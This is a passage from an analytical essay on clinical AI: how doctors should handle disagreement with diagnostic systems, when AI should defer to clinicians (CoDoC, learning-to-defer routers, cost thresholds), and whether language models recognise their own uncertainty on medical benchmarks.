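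Kempt and Nagel consider the objection that a sufficiently accurate, certified system should count as a second opinion. They reply that accuracy can decide a dispute in favor of one side but can't resolve it, and that if the doctor just followed the machine and it was wrong, nobody would be responsible for the mistake. They compare the machine to a colleague with an excellent record who gives a dissenting diagnosis and dies before explaining it. They think the doctor in charge could not simply adopt that diagnosis.

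The comparison is not very convincing. If the dead colleague's note mentioned a torn aorta, a good doctor would order the scan, because the note is no less likely to be true now that its author can't take the blame. Kempt and Nagel also accept that legal responsibility usually stays with the doctor in charge, whoever gives the second opinion. Their point about reasons is also somewhat dated, because a language model will give reasons and reply to objections, although the doctor can't be sure that those reasons produced its answer.

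They worry less about deskilling than about over-reliance, because doctors would still make the first diagnosis and settle the disputes. A doctor might consult the system before forming an opinion, much as some drivers have trusted an autopilot with tasks it was not certified for. They propose only one remedy, stricter professional ethics. They also concede that the rule gives up some of AI's speed and doesn't help where there are no doctors. There, they would let laypeople use a suitable system, since the need for care outweighs the worry about responsibility.

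Pozzi and colleagues object to consulting a second doctor because a pulmonary embolism needs prompt treatment and the second doctor might recommend yet another option, such as a clot-dissolving drug. Neither objection seems strong in this case. Dr. Parker plans to watch a stable patient, which leaves time for a phone call, and doctors reserve clot-dissolving drugs for exceptional cases. A better objection is that a second doctor has no special authority on how this patient should weigh the risk from the clot against the risk of bleeding.

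### What the rule of disagreement misses

Jongsma and Sand (2022) reply in *Agree to disagree* that agreement needs justifying too. A doctor and a system may reach the same answer for different reasons or by coincidence, and both may be wrong. Pozzi and colleagues add that this "false confirmation" can make the doctor surer of her mistake. Jongsma and Sand argue that the rule should therefore also require another doctor when the first doctor and the system agree. AI would then slow diagnosis instead of speeding it up, which they think may be a reason to reject the rule.

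In the earlier worked example, 1,000 of 10,000 patients have the disease. If the doctor's errors and the AI's are independent, the two agree about 8,120 patients and are both wrong about 110 of these, missing 20 who are sick and flagging 90 who are healthy. Jongsma and Sand are right that agreement doesn't guarantee a correct answer, but only about 1 in 74 of the agreed answers is wrong, while either the doctor or the AI is wrong in every disputed case. It therefore makes sense to send the second doctor to the disputed cases first.

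Correlated errors would make things worse, and the harm would be easy to overlook because the rule would appear to run more smoothly. Suppose the doctor and the AI are each as accurate as before, but the number of sick patients they both miss rises from 20 to 80. The number they disagree about then falls from 260 to 140. The rule requires fewer consultations, but it fails to flag four times as many missed cases.

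If their errors are independent, the first doctor and the AI disagree about 1,880 patients, or nearly one in five, which creates a lot of work for second doctors. The table shows the results if the second doctor is as good as the first, errs independently of both earlier opinions and breaks the tie. The last two columns repeat the calculation for an AI with 99% sensitivity and specificity instead of 90%.

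| Who decides | Sick patients missed (90% AI) | Healthy patients flagged (90% AI) | Sick patients missed (99% AI) | Healthy patients flagged (99% AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 200 | 900 | 200 | 900 |
| AI alone | 100 | 900 | 10 | 90 |
| Rule of disagreement | 72 | 252 | 43 | 106 |

When the AI is 90% accurate, the rule does much better than the doctor or the AI alone. When the AI is 99% accurate, the rule still requires 1,178 consultations and does worse than letting the AI decide. The two doctors outvote this more accurate AI about 208 times, and they are wrong in about 129 of those cases.

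Kempt and Nagel's wording leaves open whether the second doctor should know the AI's answer. If she does, and simply adopts it half the time, the number of healthy patients flagged with the 90% AI rises from 252 to 576. Hiding the AI's answer from her isn't enough if the hospital calls her only after disagreements and the question is whether the patient has the disease, because she can then infer the AI's answer from the first doctor's opinion.

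A clinician who reviews the disagreements could record her own opinion before hearing the doctor's or the machine's. The hospital could also send her a random sample of the cases where the two agreed, without telling her which they are. It could then estimate how often the doctor and the machine are wrong together, with much less work than reviewing every agreement.

### Asking what the disagreement is about

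Pozzi and colleagues think the usual answers mistakenly treat a disagreement as a contest that one authority has to win. They say the doctor should first ask why the two disagree. PE-TER may lack evidence that Dr. Parker has, such as how much the patient seems to be suffering. The two may have the same evidence but give different weight to the earlier bleeding. Or they may differ in values, since both recommendations are cautious, one about the clot and the other about the bleeding.

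Depending on the answer, the doctor might repeat a test, look for more evidence, change a dose or refer the patient to a different specialist. Pozzi and colleagues also value disagreement because it makes doctors more aware of what they don't know. *Computer Says*, an editorial by Starke, Drogt and Jongsma in the same journal, treats this humility as a condition for people and AI to work together.

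In the embolism case, Dr. Parker could check whether PE-TER had the patient's record of bleeding. The system can supposedly tailor its advice to patients at high risk of bleeding, but Pozzi and colleagues later describe it as comparing this patient with others who were stable and generally healthy. If it didn't have the record, she would have a good reason to discount its advice. If it did, and the dispute is about which risk to run, she should ask the patient before she asks another doctor.

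Some disagreements have no middle course, and where one exists, it is not necessarily safer than either original recommendation. For example, a short course of anticoagulant still exposes the patient to some risk of bleeding, with no benefit if the clot never needed treating.

Pozzi and colleagues conclude that no standard protocol should govern every disagreement. They are probably right, but they criticize the official guidance for not saying when to overrule the system, and their own advice has much the same gap. A junior doctor on a night shift needs a default, and calling another doctor seems a reasonable one when there is time and nothing she can check explains the disagreement.

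### Letting the machine decide alone

All of these proposals keep a doctor in the decision. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (*JAMA*, August 2026), Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues argue that this is likely to make care worse. They say language models already rival or outperform doctors at taking a history, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines and managing chronic disease. They argue that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, it is also better than doctors and AI together. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some clinical work by 2030.

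Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) cites two reviews of how people perform with AI. A 2024 meta-analysis covered 106 experiments, at least 20 of them medical. Pairing people with AI improved results when the people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of doctors and AI did not outperform AI alone. The essay attributes the teams' poor results partly to algorithm aversion, people's tendency to override an algorithm even after learning that it is more accurate.

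In one direct comparison, OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists ranked it first in 15.9% of a 302-case subset. Most of the evidence comes from simulated cases, but one randomized trial involved real patients with type 2 diabetes. Those who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for those whose doctors adjusted it.

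In *Ezekiel Emanuel* (Southwick, 2026), Emanuel says that the better AI becomes, the more likely a doctor's correction is to be wrong. The 99% columns of the table support this for a rule that lets two doctors outvote the machine. But a doctor who errs independently still provides some evidence, and a hospital that weighted it properly would do at least as well on average as with the AI alone. The meta-analysis shows that people tend not to achieve this, which is a serious practical problem, but it can't rule out an arrangement that would.

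Some of the replies to the essay are stronger than others:

- The cardiologist Eric Topol, whom Southwick quotes, objected that the claim "remains unproven" because the studies were not of real-world medicine. This is fair for most of the evidence, though less so for the insulin trial.
- Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians*, argues that doing better on measurable steps need not make patients healthier, and cites a trial in Kenyan clinics where AI support improved clinicians' records but not the rate of treatment failure. The general point is sound. But the trial tested clinicians with AI, so Emanuel could cite it as one more disappointing partnership.
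- John Whyte, the head of the AMA, told Axios, in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), that performing a diagnostic test is not the practice of medicine. That fits Dr. Parker's dilemma quite well, but many medical decisions do depend mainly on getting the diagnosis right.

The physician Vinay Prasad says doctors reacted fiercely to the essay online, though he thinks its central claim is "absolutely possible". EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports a survey in which 99% of physicians wanted to keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations. That is evidence of what doctors will accept, but weak evidence of who makes better decisions. Two of the essay's authors also have a stake in the answer. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an online primary-care company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI.

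Letting AI decide alone would also remove the disagreements that can reveal its mistakes. If Dr. Parker had never formed an opinion, nobody would have had reason to ask whether PE-TER knew about the bleeding. A hospital could recover some of those disagreements by having doctors independently review a sample of the AI's decisions.

Emanuel says few studies have taken place in real clinics partly because the arrangements for regulation, liability and payment don't exist. Insurers, for example, have no category for care without a clinician, as epocrates points out in its summary of the essay. Tasks like adjusting insulin seem the best place to start, because they have a clear target and a wrong dose soon shows up in blood sugar readings.

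## Deferral rules tested on past cases

Much clinical work falls between simple tasks, such as adjusting insulin, and tasks too delicate for a machine to have any role. For this work, a hospital might let a system decide some cases and hand the rest to clinicians. The hospital then needs a rule for choosing which cases to hand over. Researchers have mostly tested such rules on past cases whose outcomes they already know.

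### The cost of an error and the cost of a clinician's time

A system should defer when its own expected cost of error exceeds the clinician's expected cost of error plus the cost of her time. Let p be the probability that the AI is wrong about this case, q the probability that the clinician would be wrong, L the cost of an error and T the cost of her review. The system should defer when

p × L > q × L + T, which is the same as p > q + T/L.

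In an invented example, an error counts as a loss of 100, a review counts as a loss of 2, and the clinician errs on 5% of cases. The average loss from deferring is 5 + 2 = 7, so the AI should defer when its own risk of error is above 7%. If the clinician errs on 25% of a difficult type of case, the average loss from deferring one of those is 27, and the threshold rises to 27%.

Low confidence alone is not a good enough reason for an AI to defer. Suppose the AI has a 10% risk of error on an ordinary case, where the clinician's risk is 7%, and a 20% risk on a difficult case, where the clinician's is 27%. The AI should hand over the ordinary case and keep the difficult one. If a hospital told it to defer whenever its risk of error passed 15%, it would make the wrong choice about deferring in both cases.

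Some errors also do more harm than others. If a missed cancer counts as 1,000 units of harm and a needless recall as 20, then clearing a mammogram with a 1% chance of cancer has an expected harm of 10, while recalling one with a 60% chance has an expected harm of 8. A radiologist's time may therefore be better spent checking the first mammogram, even though the AI is more confident about it.

The cost of review changes from hour to hour, since a specialist's time is worth more when she is busy. If T rises from 2 to 10 in the first example, the threshold rises from 7% to 15%. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that learns to predict the result of each option and lets the hospital enter the current cost afterward, without retraining. It matched or outperformed the methods it was compared with in three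 tests, one of which used recorded interactions between radiologists and an AI.

### Estimating the two risks

The rule needs both p and q, but some early work dealt with only one. Kompa and colleagues concentrate on the model's own uncertainty, and criticize four of the most widely cited medical models published since 2016 for having no way to abstain. One remedy they describe gives a model a penalty of 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong answer and a fixed α for abstaining, so abstaining minimizes the expected penalty whenever the model's risk of error is above α. In the invented example, α would be 0.07. But that single number has to represent whatever happens after the model abstains, and the model would pass the difficult case to a clinician who is more likely than the model to get it wrong.

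A model's estimate of risk can also be unstable. Kompa and colleagues trained 1,000 versions of a heart-disease model on random resamples of one data set. The average risk estimates for two patients were fairly similar, at 55% and 65%, but the estimates for one varied twice as much. The researchers suggest gathering more information about the patient whose estimates varied more before deciding. That seems sensible, though the hospital can't tell from the variation whether a clinician would do any better.

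Conformal inference gives a set of possible diagnoses instead of a single one. The set contains the right diagnosis with a chosen probability, say 90%, and a system could defer whenever the set includes both "healthy" and "diseased". But the 90% is an average over all patients, and no general method can guarantee it for each individual.

In *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2018) wanted to predict which patients doctors would disagree about, so that those patients could see a second doctor. They used retinal photographs that doctors had graded from 1 to 5 for diabetic eye disease. For more than 20% of the images, the doctors disagreed about whether the patient needed a specialist.

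Raghu and colleagues trained a model to predict doctors' disagreement directly, rather than training a classifier to predict the grade and expecting disagreement wherever it spreads its probabilities widely. They proved that direct prediction avoids a bias that arises because doctors have information the model lacks. In their simplest illustration, each patient has a number, usually near −1 for one diagnosis and near +1 for the other. Doctors see the number, but the model is given only its size, without the plus or minus sign. The best a classifier can do is give each diagnosis 50% for every patient, even though the diagnosis is doubtful only when the number is close to zero. A model trained on doctors' disagreements can learn which cases are doubtful, because that depends only on the number's size.

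The direct models had a small advantage on the retinal photographs. Given one image that doctors disagreed about and one that they mostly agreed about, the best direct model scored the first higher 78.1% of the time, compared with 76.6% for the best classifier. In a smaller set, three doctors had discussed each image and agreed on a grade. The direct models ranked these images by difficulty about as well as separate grades from five doctors would have, and the classifiers about as well as grades from four.

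Using these predictions to decide when a machine should hand a case to a single doctor would be a mistake. If doctors disagree about a patient, some of them must be wrong, so q is high and the machine should be slower to defer. Sending the case to several doctors who discuss it is more promising, since a panel probably makes fewer mistakes than one of its members.

### Learning to defer

Learning to defer takes both risks into account. Designers train a second component, the router, on old cases for which they have the right answer, the model's answer and a clinician's answer. The router then chooses whether to use the model's answer or the clinician's for each new case. To test the router, the designers run it on other old cases, take the stored answer from the model or clinician it picks, and count the errors.

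In *To Ask or Not to Ask*, Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025) describe the usual way of scoring a system that can defer to a human. Each error adds a penalty of 1, whoever makes it, and each case sent to the human adds a further penalty. They note that most of the literature sets this further penalty to zero, which leaves the clinician's time out of the score. Setting it to zero in the invented example would lower the two thresholds from 7% and 27% to 5% and 25%.

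A hospital that can't put a price on its clinicians' time can instead limit the share of cases they review, which has much the same effect. Pugnana and colleagues prove that the best policy under such a limit is for the system to ask for help on the cases where help most reduces the expected error, until it reaches the limit.

Pugnana and colleagues also show that choosing between human and machine can waste information. Suppose a patient has one of four conditions. The vital signs, which only the machine has, narrow these to two, and the history, which only the doctor has, narrows them to a different two. Each is right half the time, and so is any rule that picks one of them to decide. Combining the vital signs and the history would give the right answer every time. They therefore propose that the machine should sometimes request information from the clinician to use in its own prediction,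 instead of handing over the decision.

### CoDoC

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) tested deferral on a much larger scale, with mammograms and chest X-rays. Most of the researchers worked at Google or DeepMind, and *Nature Medicine* published a version of the study in 2023. Their system, CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), is an add-on for a diagnostic AI that the hospital can't alter, such as a commercial product.

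DeepMind's *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* explains that, for each past case, CoDoC needs the AI's score between 0 and 1, the clinician's reading, and the true diagnosis, for example from a biopsy. CoDoC never uses the image. For each score, it estimates whether deferring to the clinician would have improved the results.

Suppose the AI clears all mammograms that it scores at about 0.3. Of 1,000 past women with that score, 10 had cancer, and radiologists recalled 8 of them and 60 of the 990 healthy women. Deferring to radiologists at this score would therefore find 8 more cancers but add 60 needless recalls. At high scores, where the AI recalls everyone, deferring would spare some healthy women a recall but miss some cancers. The designers decide how much weight to give sensitivity and specificity, and CoDoC defers wherever the weighted gain is positive. Because few past cases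 have exactly the same score, CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighboring scores. Smoothing made little difference with large data sets but improved the results on new cases when there were few past cases to learn from.

For the main test, Dvijotham and colleagues developed CoDoC on 60,755 British mammography cases and tried it on cases from 25,856 other women at two screening centers in England. Of these women, 414 had biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. British screening, like Sweden's, uses two readers, and sometimes a third decides between them.

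| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity | Human readings per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% | 1 |
| Two readers, with a third if needed | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| CoDoC, deferring to one reader | 64.4% | 96.5% | 0.15 |
| CoDoC, deferring to the full double reading | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |

The sensitivities look low partly because they count cancers that appeared up to three years after the scan. Compared with ordinary double reading, the last arrangement would have found about 3 more of the 414 cancers and wrongly recalled about 200 fewer healthy women, with a third of the work. Dvijotham and colleagues put the reduction in false positives at 25%, although the specificities in the table imply about 20%. Either way, the result is impressive for a program whose only input is a score.

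Some of their other claims are more doubtful. They write that CoDoC with a single reader was more accurate than double reading, at 15% of one reader's workload. By their figures, it would have missed about 13 more cancers and spared about 100 women a needless recall, so whether it was better depends on how much worse a missed cancer is than a needless recall. With another setting, CoDoC and double reading together found about 14 more cancers than double reading alone but wrongly recalled about 250 more women. They call the specificity of this combination "non-inferior" because they allowed it to be up to five percentage points lower, which for this many women would mean more than 1,200 extra recalls.

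CoDoC also improved on a different mammography AI at a New York hospital. It matched the radiologists' sensitivity of 96.7%, raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9% and cut the number of readings by 53%. The sensitivity figure is very uncertain, because the test set contained only about 30 cancers.

The tuberculosis results show that deferral adds little when the AI is much more accurate than the clinician. Dvijotham and colleagues used chest X-rays from 23,954 people at three screening centers in Dhaka, half of them for testing, and paired radiologists with each of five commercial AI systems. CoDoC reduced false positives by 5–15% for three of the systems but gave no improvement for the two best. To check whether a better rule could have helped, they trained CoDoC on the test answers and let it defer over as many as ten separate ranges of scores. Even then it barely improved on these two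 systems, which were much more accurate than the radiologists. In the terms of the cost rule, q was lower than p at hardly any score, so consulting a radiologist would not have been worthwhile even at no cost.

### A third route, with guidance

A clinician who receives a deferred case from CoDoC gets no help from the AI. Strong, Men and Noble (2024), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, built a system that does offer some. Their language model reads a medical report, such as one on a spinal scan, and estimates the probability of a disorder. If the probability is too close to 50%, the case goes to a human along with the model's best reason for the diagnosis and its best reason against. This system defers on low confidence alone, without considering how well the human is likely to do. (How far a language model's confidence deserves belief is a separate matter.)

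Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, combine guidance with a router that has learned from human answers. It can send a case by one of three routes:

- The AI decides alone.
- A radiologist decides without seeing the AI's output.
- A radiologist decides after seeing it.

The third route is useful because guidance helps radiologists on some cases and misleads them on others.

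Sun and colleagues' main data set, Collab-CXR, has 324 chest X-rays, which come from Stanford's hospitals according to *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*. Up to ten radiologists judged each image with and without AI assistance. The team used the 14 findings that the AI also covered, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, and treated each finding on each image as a separate decision. Because different radiologists had read different images, the team pooled the readings into one imaginary radiologist. A pooled opinion is probably more accurate than one from the single radiologist a hospital would ask.

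They also used two larger data sets, CheXpert and VinDr-CXR, which contain real human readings but none made with AI assistance. For these, they simulated the AI and the guided radiologist by randomly flipping correct answers at rates that depended on the finding. The table shows the accuracy of each route when it is used for every case, then the accuracy of the best router when it chooses between two routes and among three.

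| Data set | AI alone | Radiologist alone | Radiologist with guidance | Best two-route router | Best three-route router |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collab-CXR | 92.0% | 91.9% | 92.3% | 92.0% | 97.5% |
| CheXpert (part simulated) | 91.0% | 90.2% | 90.1% | 95.0% | 98.8% |
| VinDr-CXR (part simulated) | 93.3% | 94.0% | 93.9% | 95.3% | 96.9% |

On Collab-CXR, the best three-route router sent 38.2% of decisions to a radiologist, either with or without guidance. The two-route version, which has no guidance option, did no better than the AI alone. Sun and colleagues tried four kinds of router, repeating each experiment on 20 random splits of the data. A small, simple neural network did best. A router trained with a mathematically principled loss function from the deferral literature did worse, reaching at most 94.4%.

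Surprisingly, the best router used only the name of the finding and nothing from the X-ray. It reached 97.5%, and adding the basic image features lowered that to 94.4%, perhaps because 324 images are too few to learn from. This router is effectively a fixed list that assigns each of the 14 findings to the AI, a radiologist or a guided radiologist. Such a list could be very useful, but it can't pick out the difficult patients. It also sends the same findings to a radiologist for every patient, so if it sends any at all, a radiologist still has to open every X-ray, and the saving in work is much smaller than 38.2% suggests.

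The size of the improvement is also puzzling. A fixed list can reach 97.5% only if, for most findings, at least one route is almost always right, even though each route averages about 92%. Choosing between the AI and the unguided radiologist should then have helped at least a little, but it didn't. Sun and colleagues suspect that the two-route router overfitted a small data set. The part-simulated data can't settle this, because the simulation fixed how much the three routes differed on each finding. A larger set of real readings with and without guidance would be much better evidence.

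Their formal description of deferral includes a cost for using the clinician, but they give no figure for it and report only accuracy. With the invented costs of 100 for an error and 2 for a review, the three-route router on Collab-CXR would cut error costs by 550 per 100 decisions compared with the AI alone, and add about 76 in review costs. A review would have to cost more than 14 to cancel the benefit. But accuracy counts a missed disease the same as a false alarm, and without separate figures for each, a hospital can't work out its own costs.

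### What stored answers leave out

A replay assumes that the clinician would have given the same answer if the router had sent her the case. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested this with wildlife photographs. Participants looked for animals in 80 images that an AI had deferred. For each image, they were told that the AI had deferred, shown its prediction, given both, or given neither. They were significantly more accurate when they knew about the deferral but not the prediction. Stored answers from people who knew neither would have given the wrong estimate of the team's performance.

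In medicine, telling clinicians that a model is deferring may itself affect their decisions for the worse. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 clinicians written cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure, who might have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination. On the conditions that the AI tended to get wrong, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw its wrong predictions. Other clinicians saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of those predictions. A replay of past cases would have assumed that they decided as well as clinicians without AI, and so put their accuracy at 62%. Their actual accuracy was above 50% but below 62%, and they left significantly more conditions untreated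 than clinicians who had no AI.

Some clinicians may have taken the lack of an AI prediction about a condition as a sign that the patient didn't have it, although all of them had first confirmed that it didn't mean this. The problem was worse among clinicians who had never used AI in their practice, so it may fade with experience. On the other hand, a real system would be worse at choosing which predictions to hide. Jabbour and colleagues used the true diagnoses to choose, and about 89% of the predictions they hid were wrong.

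Deferral also changes the mix of cases a reader sees. The CoDoC study reused answers from English readers who were working through ordinary screening lists, where about 16 women in 1,000 had cancer. A reader who gets only the scans a machine could not settle will probably see cancer more often and know that every scan is doubtful. She might look harder or start recalling almost everyone, and we can't tell which from her old answers.

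A clinician may also get tired. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, point out that existing routers assume clinicians perform as well at the end of a shift as at the start. They cite a radiologist who made a critical mistake after reading 162 cases in a day, when about 50 is typical. If q rises from 5% to 15% during the day, the threshold in the invented example should rise from 7% to 17%. Their router counts the cases it has already sent and adjusts accordingly, and it was more accurate than earlier methods for the same amount of human work. But they tested it on simulated humans whose decline in accuracy they had programmed themselves. The simulation also treats every deferred case as equally tiring, which seems unlikely if the router sends mostly hard ones.

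Patients and scanners also change. When Dvijotham and colleagues tested their first mammography AI on women from an American center it had not trained on, its accuracy clearly fell. CoDoC still improved on both the AI and the radiologists there, but only after they retuned it on local cases with known outcomes. They used 8,783 cases, though they say as few as 40 brought some improvement. A hospital that installed CoDoC without retuning it would be relying on the pattern of errors the AI made in earlier cases.

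Kompa and colleagues want models to become less certain when a patient is unlike those they trained on, which would lead them to defer more often on such patients. However, they cite a benchmark in which one common family of methods for estimating uncertainty worked well only on simple data sets. If the estimates don't respond to a change in the data, the extra errors may go unnoticed. Suppose a new scanner raises the AI's risk of error from 1% to 8% on images that it scores as clearly normal. The AI should now defer those images, but the router still leaves them to the AI, so no radiologist looks at them.

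## Whether language models know when they are unsure, and whether other models can check them

CoDoC relies on a classifier's score, but a language model's written diagnosis doesn't come with one. Designers have tried both asking the model how certain it is and reading the probabilities behind its answer. When neither method reveals a mistake, another model might still catch it.

### A design for "humble" AI

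An international group led by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has proposed a design called BODHI, short for Bridging, Open, Discerning, Humble and Inquiring. *Beyond overconfidence* (Cajas Ordóñez, Castro and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with HECTOR, a largely fictional assistant that reads a 78-year-old patient's chest X-ray. HECTOR gives a 72% probability of fluid in the lungs, plus or minus 11 points, with a warning that its training data came mostly from younger patients. If the doctor disagrees, HECTOR can highlight the part of the image where its reading is uncertain.

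BODHI consists of modules that developers can add to an existing AI system. One module calculates an Epistemic Virtue Score, which MIT News' *How to create “humble” AI* describes as a check on whether the system's confidence suits the uncertainty and complexity of the case. If the confidence exceeds what the evidence supports, the system flags the mismatch, then either asks for the tests or history that would resolve the uncertainty or recommends a specialist.

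A set of rules links the system's confidence and the complexity of the case to a response. The project's website, *BODHI Framework*, sets out four combinations:

| | Simple case | Complex case |
|---|---|---|
| **System is confident** | Proceed and monitor | Stay watchful and consider alternatives |
| **System is unsure** | Ask for clarification and review | Escalate to a human expert and reframe the problem |

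These rules work well for the woman with chest pain in the earlier example. Her case is complex and the system gives its leading diagnosis only a 60% chance, so it would call the cardiologist. The rules work less well for the earlier mammogram with a 1% chance of cancer, which the AI would clear alone because the scan looks simple and the AI is confident.

Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues base deferral on the stakes of the case instead of the system's confidence, so a life-threatening case goes to a human even when it looks straightforward. That would protect patients better, but in an emergency department it could send doctors a large share of the cases. Neither version compares how well the doctor and the AI are likely to do, which the cost rule in the last section requires.

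### More questions, but on which cases?

Arslan and colleagues tested a version of BODHI that works through instructions to a language model. They ran 200 written cases five times on two small models. The cases came from HealthBench Hard, the difficult part of an OpenAI benchmark that scores answers against physicians' criteria. Answer quality rose by 16.6 percentage points for GPT-4.1-mini but only 2.2 for GPT-4o-mini. The share of answers that included an appropriate clarifying question rose from 7.8% to 97.3% for GPT-4.1-mini, and from 0% to 73.5% for GPT-4o-mini.

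The reported effect sizes look very large. Cohen's d, which divides a difference by the standard deviation, was 11.56 for GPT-4.1-mini's gain in quality, and researchers usually call 0.8 large. That implies a standard deviation of only 1.4 points, far less than one would expect between individual cases, so the figure probably reflects how little the average varied between runs. If so, it is good evidence that the gain was not due to chance, but it doesn't show that most answers improved.

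A bigger problem is that a model can ask many more questions without getting any better at recognizing its own mistakes. GPT-4.1-mini asks a question in about 195 of the 200 cases. Suppose it would get 80 of the 200 wrong. Even if it were right in all 5 cases where it asked nothing, it would ask a question in all 80 wrong cases and in 115 of the 120 right ones. The likelihood ratio of a question, as a sign that the model is wrong, would then be about 1.04, so a doctor who saw one would learn almost nothing about whether to trust the answer.

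The questions may still be worth asking. It is useful to know whether chest pain runs through to the back, however sure the model is, and HealthBench Hard may contain few cases where a good doctor would ask nothing. But HealthBench gives credit for seeking missing context, so part of the gain in quality may be credit for the extra questions. GPT-4o-mini's small gain also suggests that asking more questions does little for a model that can't make good use of them. The website labels BODHI's humility module "validated" and cites a large increase in hedging. To show that the hedging is useful, the researchers would need to compare how often the model hedges when it is right and when it is wrong.

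### Conformal prediction, step by step

Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, made that sort of comparison possible with MedAbstain, a benchmark of multiple-choice medical questions that a model may decline to answer. The format lets researchers read the probability a model gives to each option. These probabilities may be badly calibrated, so Machcha and colleagues use conformal prediction, mentioned in the last section, to turn them into a set of plausible answers.

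With invented numbers, the method works like this:

1. Take 999 questions with known answers and note the probability the model gives to the correct option in each.
2. Subtract each of these probabilities from 1 to get a score. A high score means the model thought the correct answer unlikely.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and use the 900th as the cutoff. Say it is 0.85.
4. For a new question, calculate the score of every option and keep those that score 0.85 or less. In other words, keep every option with a probability of at least 15%.

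If the model gives the four options of a new question probabilities of 50%, 30%, 12% and 8%, the set contains two answers. If it gives one option 90%, the set contains only that option. Machcha and colleagues treat a larger set as a sign of greater doubt. They also try another way of scoring each option, which adds up the probabilities of all the options at least as likely as that one. In the first example, the four options score 0.50, 0.80, 0.92 and 1.

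The method works because, if the new question is of the same kind as the old ones, the score of its correct answer is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in a ranking with the 999 old scores. In nine cases out of ten, that score will be among the lowest 900, so the set will contain the correct answer. This is true even if the model's probabilities are poor, although a poor model tends to produce larger sets.

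A model that answers only when its set contains a single option may be right less than 90% of the time, even if the method guarantees that at least 90% of all sets include the correct answer. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 sets contain one option, which is correct in 516 cases, and that 384 of the other 400 sets include the correct answer. Then 900 of the 1,000 sets include the correct answer, but the single answers are right only 86% of the time.

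### What makes a model abstain

The questions in MedAbstain come from US medical licensing exams and AMBOSS, a private question bank. Machcha and colleagues made three further versions of each question. One adds an option to abstain, one leaves out details needed to answer it, and one does both. They used 30% of the questions to set the cutoff and the rest for testing.

For most models, removing essential details changed the size of the sets much less than adding an option to abstain did, even though missing details should make a model much less sure. Worked examples and step-by-step reasoning made little difference, and larger models were not consistently better at abstaining. Qwen models were slightly more accurate in "thinking" mode but abstained slightly less.

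Human annotators also reviewed a sample of the questions with missing details and judged that the model should abstain on 77.55% of them. The model abstained on only 13.16% of those, and 71.43% of its abstentions were appropriate. Machcha and colleagues conclude that the model rarely abstains unnecessarily but often fails to abstain when it should.

The results are worse than this suggests. The percentages exactly match a test of 49 questions in which the model abstained on 5 of the 38 that called for abstention and 2 of the 11 that didn't. It would then have abstained on 13% of the questions where it should have and 18% of those where it shouldn't have. There is no sign that its abstentions were better than random, though there were too few questions to show that they were worse.

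Doctors seem to abstain more selectively than language models. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) compared how physicians and models grade answers, which is a different task from diagnosis. Five language models answered 3,800 exam-style questions. Ten physicians shared the grading, and nine models graded all the answers. Graders could mark an answer correct or incorrect, or abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge it.

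The median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Seven of the nine models abstained on about 0.5% of answers or fewer, and two of those, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, graded all 19,000 answers and never abstained. The other two models, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3-4B, are very small and abstained on 6.4% and 4.2%, but Qwen3-4B abstained slightly more often on the easiest questions than on the hardest.

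Specialization may explain part of the difference. Most of the ten physicians worked in neurology departments and could reasonably decline to grade an answer about childbirth, whereas a language model has no specialty. In a sample of 200 questions, Gemini 3 Flash also agreed with the physicians' consensus on 87.8% of answers. An individual physician agreed with the other nine on 88.3%, excluding answers on which the physician abstained. Gemini 3 Flash therefore graded about as well as a physician without skipping any answers. But it disagreed with the consensus on roughly one answer in eight and flagged none of those answers as doubtful.

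The best models of late 2026 may be better at recognizing their own uncertainty than the models in these studies. Philipp and colleagues ran their models on the lowest reasoning settings, and GPT-4.1, the best-known model tested in MedAbstain, is well behind current ones. Outsiders have trouble checking this because conformal prediction of this kind needs the probabilities behind an answer, and Machcha and colleagues note that OpenAI doesn't release them for its reasoning models.

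A hospital could instead ask the model to state its confidence, or give it the same case 20 times and count how often it reaches the same diagnosis. Machcha and colleagues say such methods are hard to standardize or compare across models. Repeating the case also can't reveal a mistake the model makes every time. Whichever measure the hospital chooses, it would have to check that measure's calibration on its own past cases.

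### The cost of abstaining too often

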